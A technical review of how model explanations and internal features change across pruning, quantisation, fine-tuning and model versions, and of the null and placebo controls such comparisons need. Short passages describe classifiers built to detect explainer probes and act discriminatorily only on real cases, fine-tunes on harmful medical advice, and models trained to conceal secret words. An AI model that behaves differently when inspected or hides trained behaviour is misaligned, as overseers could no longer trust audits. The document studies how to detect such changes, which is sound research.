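Hemmat and Fatemi ask whether the change in fixes is concentrated on relevant features, but they give no values for the metric. A high share for fixes would be weak evidence on its own, because $T$ contains the features model B relies on, whether or not they are good evidence for the task. If an update makes the model rely on a misleading feature, that feature can enter $T$, and the regressions it causes will score highly too.

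Delta-Audit explains the class that B predicts, which is the true class for a fix and a wrong class for a regression. With more than two classes, the averages for fixes and regressions therefore describe different things. Explaining the true class in both groups would remove this difference, and Hemmat and Fatemi mention this option for error analysis. Small test sets are also a problem. On Wine, which has 36 test inputs, a single fix raises accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

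### Equal accuracy puts no limit on the difference

The models $2x_1$ and $x_1 + x_2$ agree on any data where $x_1 = x_2$, and their different attributions are both right. They belong to a larger family:

$$f_c(x) = 2x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

On such data the second term is always zero, so every $c$ gives the same predictions and accuracy. But occlusion at $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline gives the attribution $(2 - c,\, c)$, which is $(12, -10)$ when $c = -10$.

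Researchers have exploited this freedom deliberately. In 2019, Heo and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers to produce misleading heat maps while keeping their accuracy close to the original. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built classifiers that detected the artificial inputs generated by LIME and SHAP and applied a harmless rule to them, but a discriminatory rule to real cases. Also in 2020, Anders and colleagues changed explanations by altering a model away from the data, much as the term $c(x_2 - x_1)$ does. Because these were attacks, they show that such changes are possible, but not how often ordinary training has a similar effect.

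### A test on models from ordinary training

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) studied models that reached similar accuracy and were not designed to mislead. Metamorphic testing is used for software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester checks relations that should hold between outputs. For example, a feature with a high attribution should affect the prediction more than one with a low attribution.

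They trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets. California Housing has 8 features for predicting house prices, and Wine Quality has 11 chemical measurements for predicting tasters' ratings of red wine. They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 housing models, all boosted trees, and 27 wine models, all boosted trees or forests. They explained 50 test inputs per dataset with SHAP and LIME, then added a fixed amount to individual features and recorded how the predictions changed.

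| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature moves the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models name different top features, their sensitivities differ to match | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
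| Features with scores near zero have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features move the prediction in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The percentages are violation rates. For the second and third relations, they cover only pairs of models that meet the "if" condition, and for the fourth, they are shares of low-scoring features.

The explanations did carry information about the models. The rank correlation between a feature's attribution and its effect on the prediction was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on the housing data, and about 0.3 for both on the wine data. For random attributions, the correlation was about zero.

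The third relation is the most relevant to models with equal accuracy. When SHAP ranked different features highest for two models, the matching difference in sensitivity was missing in 66–76% of cases. Spieker and colleagues suggest that differences between explanations are therefore often artefacts of the explainer. But the relation requires two conditions to hold at once, so if each held independently with a probability of 50%, the violation rate would be 75%. The observed rates are close to that, so the disagreement between explanations predicted little about the measured sensitivities.

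That doesn't establish that the attributions were wrong, because SHAP and the sensitivity test measure different things. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives a feature its weight times its distance from the average, while adding a fixed amount to the feature tests only the weight. Take two models with the same output of 4 at the input $(0.5, 3)$, where both features average zero:

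| Model | SHAP | Top feature | Effect of adding 1 to $x_1$ | Effect of adding 1 to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 3) | $x_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | (2.5, 1.5) | $x_1$ | 5 | 0.5 |

Both attributions are exact, yet the first model is more sensitive to $x_1$ than to its top-attributed feature, $x_2$. Spieker and colleagues word the third relation in two ways, and this pair of models satisfies only the first, which requires each model to be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model is. The definition of their metric instead requires each model to be more sensitive to its own top feature than to the other model's, and the first model is not.

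### Few pairs disagreed

The third relation applies only when the top feature differs between two models, which was rare. With SHAP, this happened in 10% of comparisons on the housing data and 12% on the wine data. With LIME, it happened in 3% and less than 1%. The 16 housing models form 120 pairs, which gives 6,000 comparisons across 50 inputs, so the 76% violation rate for SHAP is based on only about 600 comparisons. These are far from independent, because they share models and inputs, and some pairs of models may differ only in the random seed.

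The pairs that disagreed may also be unusual. If two features have almost equal scores, a slight difference between models is enough to swap their order, so we should not expect a large difference in sensitivity. Reporting the violation rate separately for small and large score gaps would show whether near-ties explain the result.

LIME's agreement is even harder to interpret. On the wine data, it named the same top feature for nearly every model and input. A single measurement may dominate the prediction in all 27 models, or LIME's simple linear approximations may hide differences between them. Spieker and colleagues favour the first interpretation when they present the wine results, but later leave the question open.

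A must-change test could separate the two possibilities. The tester retrains one model without the dominant feature and wraps it so that it still accepts the original columns. LIME should then give that feature a score near zero and rank another feature first. If it does, the matching explanations it gave for the original models are better evidence that those models rely on the same measurement.

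### Pruning a language model

Compression allows a different kind of comparison, because the compressed model is derived from the original and its accuracy often falls by a measurable amount. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) compressed five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They removed up to 16 of each model's 32 or 36 attention layers, one at a time, starting with those that changed their input least. Their eight datasets covered science questions, yes/no questions, the sentiment of reviews and tweets, and whether one sentence follows from another.

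At each step, they computed LIME and KernelSHAP attributions for 200 inputs per dataset and averaged the results over three random seeds. They measured faithfulness in two ways. Let $p(x)$ be the model's probability for its predicted answer, and $r_k$ the $k\%$ of tokens with the highest attributions. Averaging over values of $k$ from 10 to 50,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \operatorname{mean}_k \big[p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r_k)\big], \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \operatorname{mean}_k \big[p(x) - p(r_k)\big]$$

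A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, because the top tokens alone should nearly preserve the prediction, low sufficiency.

Removing up to eight layers usually cost less than 6 percentage points of accuracy. Comprehensiveness sometimes changed much more than accuracy, and in some cases the two moved in opposite directions:

| Model and dataset | Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (LIME) |
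|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, yes/no questions | 0, 8 | 0.777, 0.765 | 0.282, 0.112 |
| Llama-3 8B, yes/no questions | 0, 1, 4 | 0.821, 0.820, 0.822 | 0.384, 0.088, 0.342 |
| Llama-3 8B, tweets | 0, 8, 16 | 0.520, 0.624, 0.350 | 0.016, 0.217, 0.272 |
| Qwen-3 4B, SST-2 film reviews | 0, 16 | 0.899, 0.509 | 0.391, 0.309 |
| Llama-2 7B, SST-2 film reviews | 0, 12, 16 | 0.494, 0.491, 0.491 | 0.108, −0.012, 0.246 |

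Two of these cases are weaker evidence than the others. In the second row, comprehensiveness collapsed after one layer was removed but recovered after three more were removed, even though the first layer was still missing. The low value needs a repeat run before it can be attributed to pruning. In the last row, the model was guessing on a two-class task from the start, so its stable accuracy doesn't show that its behaviour stayed the same.

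Tropeano and colleagues judged that pruning made explanations less faithful in 67 of the 80 combinations of model, dataset and explainer. They also found that faithfulness fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not in 24 of the 30 combinations for sentiment, none of the 30 for multiple-choice science questions, and 9 of the 20 for the remaining two datasets. How closely faithfulness followed accuracy therefore depended heavily on the task. They suspect that short answers are the reason, because noise in the probability of a single token isn't averaged out.

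A drop in confidence can look like a drop in faithfulness. Comprehensiveness measures how far a model's confidence falls when the tokens an explanation ranks highest are removed. Suppose removing them always leaves a two-class model at 0.5, which is pure guessing. If the original model starts at 0.9, comprehensiveness is 0.4. If the pruned model starts at 0.6, it is only 0.1, even though the explanation found everything the model was using. To correct for this, the tester can also remove random tokens from the pruned model's input and report how much more its confidence falls when the top tokens are removed.

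Four annotators marked the passages they considered relevant in a small sample of inputs. The attributions matched these passages about as well after pruning as before, even though their measured faithfulness varied. Human judgements of plausibility would therefore not have revealed the variation in faithfulness.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and introduces rounding errors. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, quantised five image classifiers to 8 and 4 bits after training. The two tasks were telling pizza from steak and telling apart two kinds of two-wheeler. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between the heat maps of each quantised network and those of the original.

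| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Rabbi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal but don't tabulate it, so their results can't show how closely changes in explanations follow changes in accuracy. They also don't report how much LIME's explanations vary between runs on the same model. The near-perfect agreement for DenseNet161 suggests that LIME's random sampling doesn't explain all the differences, but the effect of sampling may vary between networks. Without an identical-model run for each network, a correlation of 0.23 can't be attributed to rounding.

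Measured faithfulness changed little, unlike in the pruning experiments. Rabbi and colleagues blacked out regions of the image, starting with the most important, and tracked the fall in the network's confidence. They then revealed the same regions on a blurred copy and tracked the rise. A faithful explanation should produce a large difference between the areas under the two curves. For LIME on EfficientNet-B0, the difference was 0.156 for the original network, 0.179 at 8 bits and 0.141 at 4 bits. Although the maps had become very different, each was about as faithful to its own network as before.

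It may not have been a good guide to begin with, since the gap for LIME on the original MobileNetV2 was only 0.056. The comparison also lacks a random baseline, and even randomly ordered regions could produce a positive gap because a blurred photograph contains more information than a black one.

Rabbi and colleagues also looked at regressions, the images that the original network classified correctly and the quantised one did not. For these images, the average correlation between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps was negative, ranging from −0.63 to −0.05 at 8 bits. They conclude that the quantised networks used different parts of the image.

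A simpler possible cause is that the two maps explain different classes. The paper doesn't specify that both maps explain the same class, and a regression on a two-class task always switches the predicted class. Suppose a map's signed scores are $(3, 1, -2)$ for "pizza" and $(-3, -1, 2)$ for "steak". Grad-CAM discards negative scores, which leaves $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$. These two maps have a correlation of −0.76 even though they come from the same unchanged network.

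Selecting regressions also guarantees that the output changes, and for a complete explainer, a large enough output change forces some change in attribution. A fairer test would explain one fixed class and compare the regressions with fixes and with images whose scores changed just as much but whose predicted class stayed the same.

Quantisation can also affect the explanations a language model writes about its own answers. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on five datasets. Quantisation typically reduced explanation quality by up to 4.4% and faithfulness by up to 3.9%. Some 4-bit models wrote better explanations than 8-bit ones, so the decline did not simply follow the number of bits. No quantisation method was consistently best for accuracy, explanation quality and faithfulness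 together, so choosing one by accuracy alone could lead to worse explanations. These results for written explanations don't carry over directly to attributions.

### New data for the same model

Attributions can also change when the model stays the same and the data change. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) propose using such changes as a warning when a deployed model receives unlabelled inputs, so nobody can compute its accuracy. They calculate SHAP values for held-out data and for the new data, then train a classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the model is using its features much as it did before.

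The method relies on completeness. Because the model and its average output are fixed, two inputs with different predictions must have different attributions. The converse doesn't hold, as Mougan and colleagues show with the model $x_1 + x_2$. In training, $x_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges swap. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the attribution of $x_1$ moves from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats this example. Both works describe the predictions as evenly spread. The predictions actually cluster around 2, because each is the sum of two evenly spread variables, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

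In one experiment, a boosted-tree model predicted a target equal to the product of two standard Gaussian features plus a little noise. The features were independent in the original data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. With 50,000 samples from each dataset, testing each feature separately detected no difference between the datasets (p = 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on each feature's SHAP values gave p-values below $10^{-147}$.

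The comparison favours SHAP, because a test on single features can't detect a change in their correlation. The average product of the two features also rises from 0 to 0.2, so with this many samples a simple check of the average prediction should have detected the change too. Detecting the change doesn't show that accuracy fell, because the target is still the product of the two features, and a model that learned this rule well can keep applying it.

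Accuracy can also collapse without any explanation shift. Suppose a model predicts "yes" when $x_1$ is positive, and the true rule reverses so that "yes" is correct only when $x_1$ is negative. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so do the distributions of predictions and attributions, but accuracy falls from 100% to zero. Mougan and colleagues accept that no method can reliably predict such a loss from unlabelled data. An explanation shift is therefore a reason to label a sample of the new cases, but accuracy still needs checking when no shift appears.

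## Control runs when comparing checkpoints of a language model

When two classifiers score the same class, a tester can subtract their outputs and attributions directly. Checkpoints of a language model are harder to compare. Each one writes its own answer, so two attributions may explain different text. The behaviour of interest is usually a rate over many prompts, such as how often a model tells people with urgent symptoms to seek care, and the measured rate has sampling error. Internal features also need matching, because latent 512 of one model's SAE generally does not correspond to latent 512 of another's.

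The sampling error can be large. If a model recommends urgent care for 29% of 93 prompts and draws its answers at random, two runs of the unchanged model differ with a standard deviation of up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.29 \times 0.71}{93}} \approx 0.067$$

or 6.7 percentage points. Greedy decoding removes this variation, apart from rounding differences between hardware set-ups.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures the noise with a null test that compares two independent samples of answers from the same model. Most questions come in six paraphrases, whose answers are correlated, so Kaplan treats each question as the independent unit. The null test showed no difference, as expected. Most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers rather than from the AI judge that scored them, so adding questions would improve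 precision more than using a better judge.

### Explaining a shift in behaviour

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, argue that an explanation of a model update should start from a measured change in behaviour. Let $B(M)$ be the behaviour of model $M$, such as its urgent-care rate. A behavioural shift occurs when

$$\lvert B(M_{\text{post}}) - B(M_{\text{pre}}) \rvert > \varepsilon_B$$

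The tester chooses the threshold $\varepsilon_B$ to suit the metric and the application. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, a fall from 90% to 20% counts as a shift and a rise from 85% to 90% doesn't. The threshold also needs to exceed the noise floor. If the difference between two runs of an unchanged model had a standard deviation of 6.7 points, the runs would differ by more than 10 points about 13% of the time.

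A comparative explainer takes both models and the intervention between them as input. Ciaperoni and colleagues list ten requirements for such explainers and their explanations, three of which are directly relevant to testing.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Contrastive relevance | Differences that correlate with the shift, not ones that also appear when behaviour is stable |
| Robustness | The same explanation after paraphrasing prompts or retraining with new seeds |
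| Specificity | Placebo controls that separate the intervention's effect from general training drift |

Contrastive relevance depends on how the tester measures behaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice with a growing share of subtly harmful examples. Readings of its internal activations changed steadily with that share, but with reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained on correct advice until the share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same models' answers also shifted steadily. A tester who measured behaviour only with reasoning on would have wrongly dismissed the internal change as irrelevant.

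### The medical-advice experiment

Ciaperoni and colleagues illustrate their proposal by fine-tuning four language models on harmful medical advice. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The main results are for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. They measured how often it recommended urgent care in response to 93 prompts describing emergencies, using a keyword search. As a placebo, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on correct medical advice with the same settings.

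| Model | Urgent-care rate | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% | – | – |
| Harmful advice | 10.8% | −18.3 | −29.0 to −8.6 |
| Correct advice (placebo) | 36.6% | +7.5 | −4.3 to +18.3 |

The two fine-tuned models differ by 25.8 points, which is good evidence that the content of the advice mattered. The placebo doesn't rule out general drift, though. Its change is not statistically significant, but the interval includes a rise as large as the fall that harmful advice caused.

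Ciaperoni and colleagues then compared Integrated Gradients attributions. For one example prompt, "headache" had the highest score in the harmful model, but "mild" had gained the most relative to the original model. "Mild" also came first when they repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds. They count this as contrastive relevance, but showing that attribution changes correlate with the behaviour shift would require many prompts, to check whether "mild" gains more where the urgent-care recommendation disappears than where it stays.

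To locate the change inside the network, Ciaperoni and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score for two sets of activations that ignores rotation and overall scale. The models differed most at the third-to-last layer, and the profile across layers was nearly the same for paraphrased prompts and new seeds (r = 0.99). The choice of similarity measure affected the result more than prompts or seeds did. In the three larger models, plain CKA showed the largest difference at the last layer, where swapping in the original model's activations trivially restores its output. With a version of CKA that standardises each activation, the largest difference was in the middle layers for two of these models and still at the last layer for the third, for which they chose the third-to-last layer instead.

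While the harmful model generated text, Ciaperoni and colleagues also replaced its activations at the chosen layer with the original model's. This raised the smallest model's urgent-care rate from 10.8% to 22.6%. The same replacement did not raise the placebo model's rate, which they take as evidence that the effect is specific to the harmful shift. But the placebo model's rate started at 36.6%, above the original's 29.0%, so restoring the original's behaviour should lower it. The rate did fall to 28.0%, although the fall was not significant. The results are therefore compatible with the replacement restoring the original's behaviour after any fine-tuning.

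| Analysis | Repeated with new fine-tuning seeds | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent-care rate | Yes | Yes |
| Attribution change | Yes | No |
| CKA by layer | Yes | No |
| Replaced activations | Yes | Yes |
| SAE feature change | Not reported | No |

None of the analyses included an identical-checkpoint run. The lack of placebo comparisons matters more here, because any fine-tuning on medical text might increase the weight on "mild" or change the late layers. Repeating the harmful fine-tuning with new seeds would reproduce such an effect every time.

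### What a placebo fine-tune separates

A placebo fine-tune uses the same starting checkpoint, settings and number of training steps as the fine-tune being studied, but trains on neutral data. An identical-checkpoint run involves no training, so it can't show which changes further training causes regardless of the data.

| Compared with the original checkpoint | Possible sources of a difference |
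|---|---|
| A second copy of it | Measurement noise |
| A placebo fine-tune | Also further training, its randomness, and the style and format of the new data |
| The fine-tune under study | Also the content the tester wants to know about |

*Rewriting History* (2025), a study of how particular documents affect a model, measures training randomness separately. It continues training from a saved checkpoint on an altered batch of data and repeats the run on the original batch. It attributes the remaining variation to training across several processors.

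The choice of neutral data depends on the question. Correct medical advice keeps the subject constant and isolates the quality of the advice, while creative writing tests whether the subject matters. Ciaperoni and colleagues used creative writing in a second experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, where they added "but it's probably something serious" to each emergency prompt. This significantly raised the original model's urgent-care rate (95% interval 2.2 to 17.2 points). The harmful model's rate rose only from 2.2% to 3.2%, and the placebo's rise was not significant either.

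They conclude that the lost sensitivity is not specific to the medical fine-tuning. The placebo did prevent an unsupported claim, but the data are too weak to show that the placebo lost sensitivity, because its interval, −4.3 to 12.9 points, overlaps most of the original's.

A single placebo may also behave unusually. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs nearly all its harmful fine-tunes with controls that use the same prompts and format but different answers. Overall, the controls shifted by close to zero, compared with 0.233 for the harmful fine-tunes. But one control, a Ministral-3-14B model trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275, and no other control exceeded 0.090. A tester who had run only that control would have concluded that harmful answers made no difference.

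Matching the number of steps doesn't guarantee that the weights move equally far in both runs. If the model already predicts the neutral text well, its gradients are small and its weights move less. The tester should report how far the weights moved in each run, and can train the placebo for longer if the gap is large.

### A shared dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids the problem of matching features after the fact. It resembles an SAE but learns one dictionary for both models. For each input $x$, its encoder reads the activations of A and B and produces one list of latent strengths $f_j(x)$. Each latent has a separate direction in each model:

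$$\tilde h^A(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^A + b^A, \qquad \tilde h^B(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^B + b^B$$

Training makes these reconstructions close to the real activations while keeping few latents active. If B doesn't use a concept, the latent's direction in B should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, therefore label latents by the relative lengths of their directions:

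$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac12 \left( 1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^B \rVert - \lVert d_j^A \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^A \rVert, \lVert d_j^B \rVert)} \right)$$

They call a latent exclusive to A below 0.1, exclusive to B above 0.9, and shared between 0.4 and 0.6.

### False exclusive features

Minder and colleagues found two ways the original training objective causes shared concepts to be mislabelled as exclusive. That objective adds an L1 penalty of $f_j(\lVert d_j^A \rVert + \lVert d_j^B \rVert)$ for each latent.

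The penalty can remove a weak direction, an effect called complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 0.15 to A's activations and 1.0 to B's, and training minimises the squared error plus 0.4 times each reconstructed contribution. The best solution subtracts 0.2 from each contribution but can't go below zero, which leaves 0 for A and 0.8 for B. The latent then looks exclusive to B even though A also contains the concept.

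In latent decoupling, different latents represent the same concept in the two models. One shared latent with a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of $f(1 + 1) = 2f$. Two exclusive latents, one per model, have a total penalty of $f + f = 2f$ and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the penalty does not favour the shared latent.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measure how strongly a supposedly exclusive latent is present in the other model. For each model, they find the multiple $\beta$ of the latent's contribution that best fits the activations, then take the ratio $\beta^A / \beta^B$. A ratio near 0 supports the "exclusive" label, and one near 1 means the concept is equally present in both models. The ratio detects shrinkage when applied to what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling when applied to the reconstruction.

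On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 "chat-only" latents, and most failed these checks. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalising lengths, largely avoided both problems, because two exclusive latents use two of the limited places while a shared latent uses one. Its labels also predicted how much the latents affected output. Minder and colleagues added latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's output distribution over nine early tokens, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the half labelled more chat-specific did no better than the other.

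Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, point out that a narrow fine-tune changes activations rarely and slightly, so representing the change does little to reduce a crosscoder's loss. Their version adds a loss for reconstructing the difference between the models. They then examine the three latents with the most extreme relative lengths. Some latents would rank as the most extreme even if the two models were identical, so those lengths need to be compared with lengths from a null run on identical models.

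*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports that many latents labelled as shared had almost unrelated directions in the two models, and concludes that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share. That conclusion is uncertain, because separately trained models can represent the same concept in different directions.

### Training a crosscoder on two copies

If A and B are copies of one checkpoint, they contain the same concepts, so every latent should have $\Delta_{\text{norm}} = 0.5$. Any latent labelled exclusive is a false positive.

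The control passes trivially if the code gives the two decoders the same starting values, because identical activations then produce identical updates and the directions never diverge, whatever the training objective. The tester needs to start the decoders from different values or load one copy at lower numerical precision. Even then, the run can expose decoupling but not one-sided shrinkage, because each concept is equally strong in both copies. To test for shrinkage, the tester can weaken a known direction in B's activations without removing it, then check that the crosscoder doesn't label it exclusive to A.

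This control appears to be rare. In their main experiments, Minder and colleagues compare base models with fine-tuned ones. Kaplan reviews several methods that detect drift from activations or weights and finds no reported null test for any of them.

Identical checkpoints can turn up by accident. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), a study of how models develop during training, requires the hashes of all checkpoints to differ. A public copy of Pythia-2.8B failed this check because files labelled as different training steps had identical weights. Without the check, comparing those steps would have seemed to show that training had changed nothing.

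### More true differences, more false ones

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) extends the method to models with different architectures. Its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into latents for A, latents for B and shared latents. A latent reserved for A can't be used to reconstruct B.

The test used artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 were exclusive to one model or the other. Averaged over five seeds, the new crosscoder design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It usually also had a higher false-positive rate. Some false positives were shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

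Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable for safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking a false one. The share of reported differences that are false depends on how rare real differences are. If a method found 80 of the 102 exclusive concepts but also mislabelled 5% of the 1,946 shared ones, it would report 177 exclusive concepts, and 97 of them would be false.

For real models, they learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They steered one model by adding a feature's direction to its activations, steered the other with the mapped direction, and had a language model rate the similarity of the two models' resulting behaviour from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. Between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the dedicated latents got the maximum score of 5 more often than the most exclusive-looking latents of a standard crosscoder.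 However, a poor linear map could also produce a 5, because the second model would then behave differently even if it had the feature.

Comparing two copies of the same model would be a useful control. The correct map between them is the identity, so every feature should score 1. The new design would still reserve latents for each copy, and any reserved latent that stayed active would be a false positive. The number and scores of these false positives would show how much apparent exclusivity the design itself creates.

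### Scoring descriptions of a difference

Some methods describe differences between models in words, such as "model B gives shorter answers", instead of using internal features. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of producing these descriptions. In one, a language model lists differences between pairs of answers and a program groups them. The other looks for SAE features that are active more often in one model's answers than in the other's.

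Both methods generated descriptions from answers to 1,000 real user prompts. Kempf and colleagues then tested the descriptions on 500 new prompts. A language-model judge saw both answers in random order and decided which fitted the description better, or neither, without knowing which model the description referred to. If $n_+$ verdicts pick the expected model and $n_-$ pick the other, out of $n$ prompts,

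$$\text{frequency} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

An earlier score, $(n_+ - n_-)/n$, combines how often a description applies with how often it is right. The score is 0.1 for a description that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right, and also for one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time. On 500 prompts, the first is right on all 50 prompts it applies to. The second is right on 275 of 500, and guessing would do at least that well about 1.4% of the time.

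In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice. The language-model method's description had 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 prompts. Only that method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. Between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected an increase in tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Overall, the methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the language-model method gave more abstract descriptions.

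Neither found the intended change in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it, and even on those the model rarely made the assumption, and did so no more often than the original. The judge was also inconsistent, classifying two answers that contained "especially for women" differently. These scores measure whether a proposed difference is real, so missing a real difference doesn't lower them.

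Kempf and colleagues did not run a null test comparing a model with a second sample of its own answers. In such a test, accuracy on new prompts should be about 50%, but frequency could still be high because the judge is instructed to break close ties before answering "neither". The test would also show how many descriptions pass by chance. One SAE-based description of the Qwen model, about promoting aggressive growth strategies, was right on 14 of 17 prompts. Guessing would do at least that well about 0.6% of the time, so the result is not significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for the method's 40 descriptions.

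Other fine-tuned models can also serve as controls. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies models that were each trained to conceal a different secret word. A second model describes how each model's activations differ from the original's, and the paper counts how often the descriptions mention each secret word, including the wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, extra training of the describing model raised correct mentions on the test models from 9.2% to 35.8%. Wrong words mostly stayed below 2%, but "snow" appeared in up to 12.6% of descriptions of models with other secrets. Without those models for comparison, a tester could have taken every mention of "snow" as evidence of the secret word, when the describing model sometimes produces it regardless.
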